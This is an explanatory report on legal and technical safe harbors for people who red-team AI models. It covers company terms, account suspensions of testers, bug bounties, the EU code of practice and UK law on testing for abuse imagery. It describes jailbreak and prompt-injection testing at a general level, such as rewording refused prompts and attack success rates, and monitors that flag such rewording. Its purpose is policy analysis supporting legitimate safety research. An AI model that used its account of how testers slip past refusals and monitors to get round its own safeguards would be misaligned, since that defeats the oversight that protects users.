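Longpre and colleagues borrow the US Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research and extend it beyond security to any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids. The researcher must be testing solely to find or fix flaws, must take care to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to improve safety. The definition is reasonable for a judge, who can look back at what somebody did, but it's not much use for monitoring software. The software can't determine a user's purpose from a prompt, which may include a false claim to be doing research, and it can't track what the user does with the answer.

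The volume of modern testing makes the problem worse. Feffer, Qian and colleagues studied whether the instructions given to testers affect what they find (*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 2026). They had a model revise five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and produce 100 attack prompts from each. They tried every prompt on five models, including the one that had written the prompts, for 22,500 attacks in all. Only about one in six succeeded, even though software had already reworked the prompts to make them more effective.

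They ran these attacks on models with downloadable weights. Had they used a company's own service, its logs would have shown thousands of requests for dangerous material, most of them unsuccessful, with a machine rewording the failures. xAI alleges that Terry Wayne Harwood did something similar on a smaller scale by repeatedly altering his prompts after Grok refused them. A monitor that looks for reworded versions of refused requests would flag both cases.

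A human reviewer could check whether the account belongs to a university lab and whether the prompts follow a plan. But a company that closes tens of thousands of accounts a day can't review each one that closely. Longpre and colleagues also note that deliberately generating certain images can be a crime even for a well-meaning tester, and a company can't waive the criminal law.

### Seven companies in 2024

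The 23 people who wrote the Longpre paper included computer scientists, lawyers and an artist, many of whom had tested AI systems themselves. They read the public policies of seven companies and checked eight things. Four concerned access and rewards:

- whether researchers could connect their own software to the model
- whether they could see more than its final answers
- whether the company had a program for researchers
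- whether it paid people who reported security flaws, an arrangement called a bug bounty

The other four were legal protection for research, an explanation of how the company enforced its rules, reasons for particular decisions, and a way to appeal.

No company did well on all eight criteria. OpenAI and Meta offered the most access. Only Google and Inflection gave users any real explanation when they blocked something, and the paper found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Where companies promised not to sue researchers, the promise mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into an account, and left out getting a model to produce hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith, which makes such a promise hard to rely on.

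These findings are almost three years old. Some of the same researchers contributed to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. That edition added questions about bug bounties, procedures for reporting flaws, and policies on suing good-faith researchers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, partly because the index had changed its questions and added new companies. The index measures disclosure, so a high score doesn't mean that researchers have permission to test a company's models. Most of its questions concern other matters, such as training data.

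| Company | What Longpre and colleagues found in March 2024 | What has changed since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A researcher program, a bug bounty and appeals. It had extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper. | The 2025 index credited it with a bug bounty that covers its model. Its ban on bypassing safeguards has no written exception. |
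| Google | A bug bounty, but no legal protection for testing the model and no appeals process. | Its terms ban adversarial prompting except in Google's own testing programs. |
| Anthropic | Limited early access for researchers and legal protection for security work only. No appeals process. | It now hears appeals, and its anti-bypass clause allows testing with prior authorization. |
| Inflection | No researcher program, bug bounty or legal protection, but an appeals process. | Most of its staff left for Microsoft later that month. |
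| Meta | Downloadable weights, a bug bounty, and legal protection for security work only. | Its transparency score fell by 29 points in 2025, to about half its earlier level. |
| Midjourney | No researcher program, bug bounty or legal protection, but an appeals process. | It removed a threat to pursue users for money. It shared the lowest transparency score in 2025, 14, with xAI. |
| Cohere | Permission for adversarial testing if the tester reported any harmful output, but no explicit promise not to sue. | The 2025 index did not score it. |

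Anthropic's appeals process is the clearest improvement in the table. But an appeal can only restore an account that the researcher has already lost, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many successful appeals come from researchers.

### What researchers reported

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check whether those researchers had taken reasonable care.

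They also gathered observations from informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues. They report that many researchers wait to see what happens to the first people who try something, then copy whatever seemed safe. Some choose milder subjects, such as testing text when images would be more revealing. Others don't know whether to warn the company before publishing, or whether they may publish the prompts at all. The conversations also gave a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its researcher program, while applicants without connections might never hear back.

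The paper acknowledges that the sample is imperfect. It includes only people who went ahead with safety research and leaves out anyone the terms scared off completely, which could make the problem look smaller than it is. But the group was arguing for better legal protection, and people who had tested models for years without trouble had less reason to mention that, which could make the problem look larger.

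### Midjourney and the film stills

One suspended tester, Reid Southen, did go public. Southen, a film concept artist and one of the paper's 23 contributors, tested whether version 6 of Midjourney's image generator would reproduce frames from well-known films. He posted his results on X and made a video of his experiments. The Decoder, a technology site, tried the same approach and got images that looked much like Gandalf in the *Lord of the Rings* films.

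Southen said that Midjourney deleted images from his account because of his comments, banned him, and removed him from its group on the chat service Discord. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wrote up the experiments with him, reported that the company revoked Southen's access the same day and wiped his history, which serves as the record of any experiment run on the account.

Southen opened more accounts, and Midjourney suspended those too, without warning or explanation, according to Longpre and colleagues. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and blanket bans on his credit cards and email addresses made it harder to return. Midjourney may have had a better reason for banning him than his criticism, but it didn't give him one. Almost everything known about the episode comes from Southen and people who worked with him.

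Midjourney's terms at the time still contained its threat to collect money from users who knowingly infringed copyright, and added that the company might try to make them pay its legal fees. The clause was about infringement, not research, and a tester could argue that making a few copies to document a flaw is fair use. But the closer a picture came to the original film, the better it proved Southen's point about Midjourney, and the more it looked like an infringement that he had asked for. Midjourney later removed the threat.

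Longpre and colleagues describe a related clause in Llama 2's license, under which people lose access to the model if they use its outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit.

### OpenAI's hidden reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. ChatGPT hid those steps and showed users a summary written by a second model. Some people who tried to find out more received an email accusing them of "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and warning that they could lose access to the model, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* (Strawberry was the model's code name). Marco Figueroa of Mozilla was one of them, according to Lodhi's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models*.

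Nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly what triggered the emails. Some users blamed the phrase "reasoning trace", and others said the word "reasoning" had been enough. These accounts came from social media, and people who post a warning don't always mention everything they typed beforehand. The emails threatened a loss of access, which is milder than what happened to Southen.

OpenAI had a respectable reason for hiding the steps. If users could read them, it would have to train or filter them to comply with its content rules, and its own staff would no longer see the model's unedited reasoning. But it also admitted it wanted to keep competitors from copying them. It called the barrier a safeguard, which covered both purposes, and a tester curious about the model's reasoning got the same email as a rival trying to copy it. The programmer Simon Willison objected that he could no longer see how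 the model had evaluated his prompts, which he called a big step backwards.

### New restrictions in 2025 and 2026

Websites that host or resell AI models have since added their own restrictions. X's revised terms, effective January 15, 2026, explicitly forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous and very well-known jailbreaker, noticed the change. Reddit had meanwhile closed a forum about jailbreaking ChatGPT, citing a rule against interfering with the site. Such forums help abusers, but companies can also learn from them which safeguards people have already broken.

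OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through a single account, which makes the models convenient to compare. On its *Red Teaming* page, OpenRouter tells customers to get approval before red teaming any model, because most of the companies' terms don't support it. Someone who tests without approval may lose access to one company's models or to everything on the platform, so a researcher comparing 20 models could lose all of them over a complaint about one.

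Named researchers are harder to find in reports from these two years. This is weak evidence that companies have stopped suspending researchers, because most of the researchers described in the Longpre paper also preferred to stay anonymous.

### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

In July 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in the best-known American attempt to use terms of service against a critic. The group, which later estimated how many sexualized images Grok had produced, had used software to collect posts from X and published reports on the hateful content it found. X called this a "scare campaign" meant to drive away advertisers, and its lawyer told the court that the company had lost potentially tens of millions of dollars, according to Courthouse News.

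X relied on its ban on scraping rather than suing the group for defamation. To win a defamation case, a company in X's position must prove that a statement was false and that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. A contract claim requires neither. The Knight First Amendment Institute, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which all campaign for free speech, asked the court not to let X use a contract to get around those protections for speech (Knight Institute).

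At a hearing in February 2024, Judge Charles Breyer told X's lawyer that the company could recover its lost advertising revenue only if the loss had been foreseeable, according to MediaPost's *Judge Skeptical Of X Case Against Anti-Hate Speech Group*. He dismissed the suit on March 25, writing that it was about punishing the group for its speech.

X appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on September 30, 2026. One judge questioned X's theory of damages, and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court had not ruled by early December, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* page.

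An AI company could try the same approach. Suppose a tester publishes an accurate report that a chatbot will write phishing emails, and a bank cancels a large contract with the company. A defamation suit would probably fail because the report is true. But the company could sue the tester for breaking the anti-bypass clause and claim the lost contract as damages. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Breyer, such a claim would be very hard to win in a federal court in California. If it sides with X, testers will have to worry about damages much larger than the cost of their prompts. Either way, the company could still close the tester's account.

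### Four effects on research

Critics argue that the terms make researchers abandon studies, delay publication, favor open models and depend on companies for access. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

The best example of abandoned work comes from Feffer and colleagues, who asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models (those available only through the company). None replied, so the researchers dropped those models and went ahead with a narrower study. Their own account is direct evidence that a lack of permission prevented tests.

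Nobody has counted the AI studies that researchers gave up entirely, and those studies produce no papers to count. The closest figure is from research on social media. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 Ars Technica report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them. X had also ended free access to its data that year, which would have stopped some of them anyway.

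The evidence that the terms delay publication is weaker. Longpre and colleagues heard of people who shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, or held them back because they didn't know what they were allowed to release. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that developers have told some AI researchers to redact parts of their findings. But researchers also have their own good reasons to withhold findings. To prevent misuse, Feffer and colleagues cut the dangerous details from their examples and kept the full set of attacks and answers private. Computer security researchers also normally give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing. Without a record of why each paper was late, it's hard to attribute the delays to the terms.

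Researchers concentrate on a few models, though the terms are only part of the reason. In 2024 most adversarial testing involved Meta's Llama models or OpenAI's, according to Longpre and colleagues. Llama was popular partly because researchers who downloaded it couldn't lose an account for attacking it. Feffer and colleagues likewise say that licenses allowing adversarial testing influenced their choice of five open models. But open models also let researchers examine their inner workings and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. And although OpenAI's terms forbade bypassing safeguards, researchers tested its models because so many people used them.

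This concentration matters if open models behave differently from the ones most people use. Feffer and colleagues got authorized access to one company's leading closed model, which they don't name. It resisted more attacks than the open models did, although the instructions affected the results in much the same way. An estimate of how often attacks succeed on open models could therefore be badly wrong for a closed one.

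The companies' rules are the strongest evidence that researchers depend on approval. Anthropic requires prior authorization, Google exempts only its own programs, and OpenRouter wants to approve tests in advance. Feffer and colleagues, for example, tested the closed model they had permission to test and left out the others. Their team included people from Carnegie Mellon, Cornell Tech and Google, and a student at a little-known university would probably wait at least as long for a reply.

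It's less clear how much approval distorts the results. Longpre and colleagues worry that companies will favor researchers who share their values, but they don't measure this. The experiment by Feffer and colleagues suggests that a company that decides what approved testers may look for has a lot of influence over what they find, even if it never changes their conclusions. Changing the type of harm that testers were told to look for shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for switching to a different model.

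### The companies' side

AI companies have good reasons not to exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher. A criminal can use the same prompt that a tester uses to reveal a flaw. If the terms allowed jailbreaking for research, fraudsters with suspended accounts would appeal by claiming to be researchers, and the company would have to investigate their claims. Anthropic has found people using its security research program to set up fraudulent accounts. A flat ban is also easier for software to apply and for users to understand than a rule that depends on motives.

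The terms haven't stopped the research, either. Feffer and colleagues found 228 published red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, even after excluding several kinds of work. Longpre and colleagues concede that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Many published jailbreaks must have broken some company's terms, and the companies took no action over most of them.

Lawsuits seem to be rarer still. Some researchers fear being sued, including under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and this is possible, but no AI company appears to have sued a good-faith safety researcher for jailbreaking its model yet. xAI accuses Harwood of making abusive images, OpenEvidence sued a competitor, and OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking only while defending itself against the newspaper's lawsuit.

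That should reassure researchers more about legal action than about losing their accounts. A company can close an account in seconds, and an academic usually has more to lose from that than an anonymous abuser does. Lax enforcement also favors people who don't ask permission. Feffer and colleagues asked, and as a result they tested fewer models. A less scrupulous team might have tested all of them and never heard from the companies.

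## Legal and technical safe harbors for researchers

Researchers who test a model's safeguards without the company's permission risk losing their accounts, and a request for permission may go unanswered. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test in good faith. Under a legal safe harbor, the company agrees not to sue them. Under a technical safe harbor, it agrees not to suspend their accounts for the testing, or at least to give them a fair appeal. Both promises would cover testing for security flaws and for every kind of harmful output that the usage policy forbids.

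### The model from software security

The idea of a safe harbor comes from computer security, where companies have learned that outsiders will look for security flaws in their software even if uninvited. Many companies now publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which lists the systems outsiders may test and what they mustn't do, such as read customers' data. It also tells them where to send a report and how long to wait before publishing. In return, the company promises not to take legal action. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* names General Motors, John Deere and the British Ministry of Defence among the organizations that make this promise.

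Such a promise can also protect researchers from prosecution, because someone who stays within what a computer's owner has authorized usually hasn't broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law.

The US Department of Justice went further in May 2022 by telling its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA, even if the system's owner never agreed to the research. The policy doesn't protect someone who finds a flaw to extort the owner and calls it research, Legal News (2022) reported. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge. If that section advises against the charge, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes get approval.

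The Justice Department's charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) gives AI researchers limited protection. It doesn't stop companies from suing, as JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* points out, and the department can change it without asking Congress. The policy also protects only the search for a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include testing whether a chatbot will write racist jokes. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Most jailbreaks probably aren't hacking under the CFAA, but few researchers would risk a court case to find out.

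### How the two promises would work

The legal safe harbor in the 2024 proposal would protect anyone who followed the company's disclosure rules. The company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. If it sued, the researcher would have to justify her conduct in court, and a fraudster who had used research as a cover would fail to do so.

The technical promise is harder to keep because a company has to decide whether to close an account while testing is still going on. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to keep the promise.

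One option is to let outside bodies, such as universities and nonprofits, decide which researchers get access. Each would issue access keys to its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse. The paper proposes starting with the partners of the National AI Research Resource, a US government program that shares computing power and data with researchers. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as a go-between for research on its social media data.

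The other option is for the company to keep control of access but publish its criteria, explain its decisions and answer by a deadline. Researchers who lost their accounts could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

Companies would make both promises voluntarily, so they could also withdraw them. One of the paper's models for registering researchers is a program that Twitter opened in 2021 and later shut down. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) proposed the idea to the federal government that June, arguing that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but hasn't done the same for research on AI safety.

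### Reporting a flaw that many models share

A year later, 34 people from AI, law and security expanded the proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Longpre and Appel (2025) summarize in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The group was worried about flaws that transfer between models. A prompt that defeats one company's model often defeats others too, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the rest exposed.

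The paper proposes a center that would receive reports and pass them to every company affected, then to the public after a delay. Software security has had such a center since 1988, when Carnegie Mellon University set up the CERT Coordination Center. Researchers would use a standard form to describe the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. They would also state how often the prompt produces a bad answer, since a jailbreak may not work every time.

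The paper also includes legal wording that companies could adopt in their policies. Under this wording, a company would not take legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher broke its rules for testing. This would improve on the "final and sole discretion" that some companies claim, because the company would need evidence of bad faith and the researcher would no longer have to convince it of her good faith.

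### HackerOne's safe harbor

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard text that its customers can adopt to provide part of a safe harbor for AI research. By then, the Copyright Office had refused to exempt AI research from Section 1201, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy had concluded that good-faith AI research still lacked a clear legal safe harbor.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers tests for flaws and "unintended" outcomes as well as security holes. A company that adopts it promises not to sue good-faith researchers or report them, even if they bypass its technical protections. The company also exempts them, "on a limited basis", from any terms that would interfere with their research. A researcher loses the protection if, for example, she demands payment for her findings or copies the model to build a rival.

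HackerOne recommends that the company and the researcher try to agree on whether the work was in good faith, and look to common practice if they can't. The company shouldn't be able to withdraw its protection retroactively.

The safe harbor text doesn't mention account suspensions or publication. A researcher could argue that a company can't suspend her under a rule from which it has exempted her. That's a good argument if the company needs a reason to close an account, but some companies reserve the right to close accounts at their discretion. The text protects research "reported to us", so a researcher whose tests found nothing would be wise to report that too.

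Companies have to opt in to a safe harbor, and it doesn't protect people testing a company that hasn't done so. In May 2026, the AI safe harbor field was blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's main bug bounty.

### What the companies offer

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that few companies protected outside researchers. Companies have since expanded their bug bounties, but most of the expansions don't cover jailbreaks.

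Anthropic's main program, under rules dated May 7, 2026, pays for reports of flaws in its code and infrastructure. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and people who find one are asked to send the details to a separate email address. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. That promise doesn't clearly cover someone who reports a jailbreak by email. The rules also forbid tools that generate substantial traffic, which could apply to automated tests with thousands of prompts.

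Researchers in the program may publish only after Anthropic confirms in writing, and the rules set no deadline for its answer. In the meantime, they may report similar flaws to other companies. Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne program for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with hacking.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating those jailbreaks shows why companies worry about publication. Part of the score depends on how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero on that measure, while one that is already public receives the maximum score. Publishing a working prompt can therefore make the jailbreak more dangerous, but a researcher can usually publish the failure rate without the prompt.

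OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March. It accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack another person's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. An attack that works 30% of the time would not meet this high bar, but a criminal who tried it on ten people would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

The bounty also covers answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, although OpenAI threatened in 2024 to cut off people who asked about that reasoning.

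Jailbreaks remain out of scope, including those that only produce rude language or facts that a search engine would find, so the tester who got a chatbot to answer a school chemistry question would earn nothing. OpenAI runs private programs for certain dangers, such as biological weapons, but researchers have to apply to join. OpenAI makes no promise about lawsuits or testers' accounts in the announcement or on its general disclosure page, which refers readers to the bug bounty rules.

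Google, too, tells people to report jailbreaks and harmful answers through its products' feedback tools instead of its AI bug bounty. This makes the exception in its terms less useful, because that exception applies to testing within Google's own programs.

Companies can reasonably decline to pay for every jailbreak, because they would receive thousands of trivial ones and many have no simple fix. But they could permit a test without paying for what it finds. Companies now often clearly allow only tests for the flaws they will pay for.

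### The European code and the British plan

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the 2024 proposal. The European Commission published it in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and to publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. Technical retaliation would presumably include closing an evaluator's account.

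The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, and they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. The company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. Anthropic's bug bounty sets no limit on how long the company can delay publication.

However, the code protects only evaluators whom a company has accepted. It also addresses "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so a study of fake bank letters might not qualify. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

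Britain has been planning a narrower protection. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defense to the Computer Misuse Act for researchers who find and report security flaws, subject to safeguards. If Parliament wrote this into law, courts would have to apply it, whereas the American policy only guides prosecutors. But the defense would help someone who jailbreaks a model only if jailbreaking counted as unauthorized access, and it wouldn't stop a company from closing their account.

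| Protection | Who qualifies | Which tests | Accounts protected? | Publication | Who decides good faith |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues | Anyone who follows the disclosure rules, with vetting or an appeal for accounts | Security flaws and harmful outputs | Yes | Allowed after notice to the company | A court, or ideally an outside reviewer for accounts |
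| Justice Department policy | Any good-faith security researcher | Security flaws | No | Not addressed | Federal prosecutors |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Anyone testing a company that has adopted it | Security flaws and harmful outputs | Not expressly | Not addressed | Company and researcher together |
| Anthropic's main bug bounty | Researchers who meet its conditions | Security flaws | Not mentioned | After written confirmation | Anthropic |
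| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | People who apply | Listed kinds of abuse, but not jailbreaks | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators the company accepts | Systemic risks | Yes | Normally within 30 business days | The company at first, under conditions in the code |
| British plan for hacking law | Security researchers who meet safeguards | Security flaws | No | Not settled | A court |

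### One tester, with and without protection

Suppose a doctoral student in Ohio wants to know whether a chatbot is more likely to write fake bank letters in Hausa than in English. She has accepted terms that forbid bypassing safeguards, and she has used software to prepare 3,000 prompts.

A researcher starts testing a chatbot on a Monday without a safe harbor. The chatbot refuses most of her first 500 prompts, and on Wednesday the company's monitoring software flags her account and sends a warning. She writes to ask for permission, but nobody replies, so she carries on. The following Tuesday, the company suspends her with 1,400 prompts still to run. A second project stops too, because she was using the same account to translate interviews with farmers.

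When a researcher appeals the loss of her account, her best argument is that she was testing the safeguards, which amounts to admitting that she broke the rules. The reviewer has heard the same story from many fraudsters and rejects it. The researcher could open a new account, but that would weaken her claim to good faith and might increase her risk under the CFAA. Without access, she publishes only half of her study and can't check whether the fix the company later announces works.

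A legal safe harbor alone would change little for a researcher who has lost her account. She could publish without worrying about a lawsuit, but the company is unlikely to sue her anyway, and the safe harbor would not restore her account.

Suppose a company has adopted the technical safe harbor sketched in an appendix to the 2024 paper. Before starting, a researcher registers her name, university, account key, timetable and the forbidden topics she plans to test. If the company's software later flags her, a reviewer looks up the key and checks that she belongs to a recognized institution, that her prompts match her plan, and that she hasn't broken the disclosure rules, for instance by publishing a flaw without warning the company. If she passes, her account stays open.

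In the second week, someone uses her account to request malware, which her plan didn't mention. The company suspends the account and writes to her supervisor. A labmate had borrowed her key. She appeals, the university vouches for her, and an independent reviewer restores the account within the 30 days suggested in the appendix. The labmate gets his own key.

When she finishes, she reports that the chatbot wrote the letter in 18 of every 100 attempts in Hausa and 2 of every 100 in English. The company asks for 60 days to fix the problem. A coordination center, if one existed, could warn other companies during that time. She then publishes the rates without the working prompts. When she repeats the test, the Hausa rate has fallen to 3 in 100.

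Registering a researcher's account with the company could mean that she no longer tests the product the public uses. The company could give her account stricter filters than everyone else gets, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars once detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. It could also distort her results by accident, if it switched off filters on her account to keep them from interrupting the research.

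An outside body could reduce the first risk by keeping the register and confirming a researcher's identity only after the company flagged her account. The filters would have to stay on, and the protection would apply only to what happened after the flag.

### Impostors and insiders

One objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbor's protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so falsely claiming to be a researcher wouldn't help anyone. This answer works well for the legal safe harbor, because a fraudster who sends fake letters hasn't acted in good faith, whatever he wrote on a form.

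It works less well for the technical promise, because a criminal benefits immediately from an account that stays open during an investigation. Appeals are particularly vulnerable to false claims. Suppose 100,000 people lose their accounts for jailbreaking and all of them appeal by claiming to do research, but only 100 are researchers. A very good reviewer who recognizes 95% of the researchers and wrongly believes only 2% of the others would restore the accounts of 95 researchers and 1,998 impostors.

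Registration makes it more likely that an approved person is a genuine researcher, because far fewer impostors would bother with the forms, though some criminals would, as Anthropic has found. If 1,000 people registered and 800 of them were genuine, the same reviewer would approve 760 researchers and four impostors. Those numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it's easier to check researchers before they start than to identify them among banned users.

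Checking researchers in advance strengthens another objection, that it favors insiders. The criteria in the appendix include whether a researcher belongs to a recognized institution. Reid Southen, the film artist whom Midjourney banned, had no university to sponsor him. He would have needed a nonprofit to do so, and a cautious one might have hesitated because it would have been responsible for whatever he did with its key.

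Longpre and colleagues admit that companies would severely limit outside vetting if they picked only a few partners or excluded their critics. They want an independent program to help choose the partners, and suggest including international universities and nonprofits such as EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online community. That would help students in Ohio more than artists in Michigan.

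This objection applies more strongly to company-run programs. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network through applications and commissions their work, and that some may work as little as five to ten hours a year. These testers can find serious flaws, but OpenAI decides what they examine.

A sensible compromise would be to give everyone the legal promise and a proper appeal, and reserve advance approval for tests that need thousands of prompts or involve the most dangerous subjects. Someone like Southen, who made a modest number of film stills, could then rely on the appeal. The company would still have to pay for reviewers who could tell him apart from a pirate.

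### What a company can't permit

A company can waive only its own rights. If a researcher reaches a model through a reseller such as OpenRouter, the model's developer can't stop the reseller from closing her account. If a test produces a picture of a real person, that person can still sue. HackerOne's text also states that a company can't waive third parties' rights, and offers only to make it known, if the researcher asks, that she was acting in good faith.

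The same limit applies to most criminal law. Permission matters in a hacking case because the crime consists of acting without it, but it makes no difference under laws against child sexual abuse material, which ban the images themselves. After Grok users made sexualized images of children, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn urged companies to test their models rigorously for such output. She added that companies are afraid to do so because the law doesn't adequately protect well-meaning testers from prosecution, according to a New York Times article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*.

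Making or possessing AI-generated abuse images is illegal in Britain, as the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms. A tester who checked whether an image generator would produce one therefore risked committing a crime if it did, according to *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove such material from the internet.

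The new Act lets ministers solve this with a "technology testing defence", by permitting particular organizations to carry out tests that would otherwise be criminal. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities like the foundation as likely candidates. The defence also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, as the Home Office minister David Hanson explained (Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

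Ministers must first make regulations, and a memorandum published by the UK Parliament specifies that both Houses must approve a draft. The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but only some of it took effect that June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

This protection differs greatly from the one Longpre and colleagues proposed. It depends on who the testers are and whether ministers have approved them, so good intentions alone are not enough. That seems right for this material, because the images can show real children and a defense that anyone could claim after an arrest would appeal to offenders.

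American federal law has no comparable exception for testers. The Supreme Court held in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002) that the First Amendment protects some wholly invented images, but obscene images and images altered to show an identifiable child are still illegal. A tester can't know in advance which kind a model will produce. Arkansas and some other states exempt adversarial testing from their possession laws, but these exemptions don't protect testers from the stricter federal laws, as Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains.

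Companies can do some testing without creating illegal images, such as checking whether a filter stops a request before the model produces anything. But that doesn't show what the model would do if the filter failed. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, from the industry group Tech Coalition, acknowledges legal and ethical limits on what testers can generate directly.

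Pfefferkorn told Tech Policy Press that the most effective solution would be a narrow law allowing technology companies to test their models for such material without fear of prosecution. The Justice Department could also publish a letter promising not to prosecute this kind of testing, much as it did for security research in 2022. A letter would be quicker, but a later administration could withdraw it, and a company's lawyers might not want to rely on it for a crime this serious.

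Neither country would currently protect the student in Ohio, or her counterpart in Leeds, if she ran such a test on her own. The student in Leeds would need her university to get permission from ministers. The student in Ohio could still go to prison even if the chatbot company promised never to sue her or close her account.
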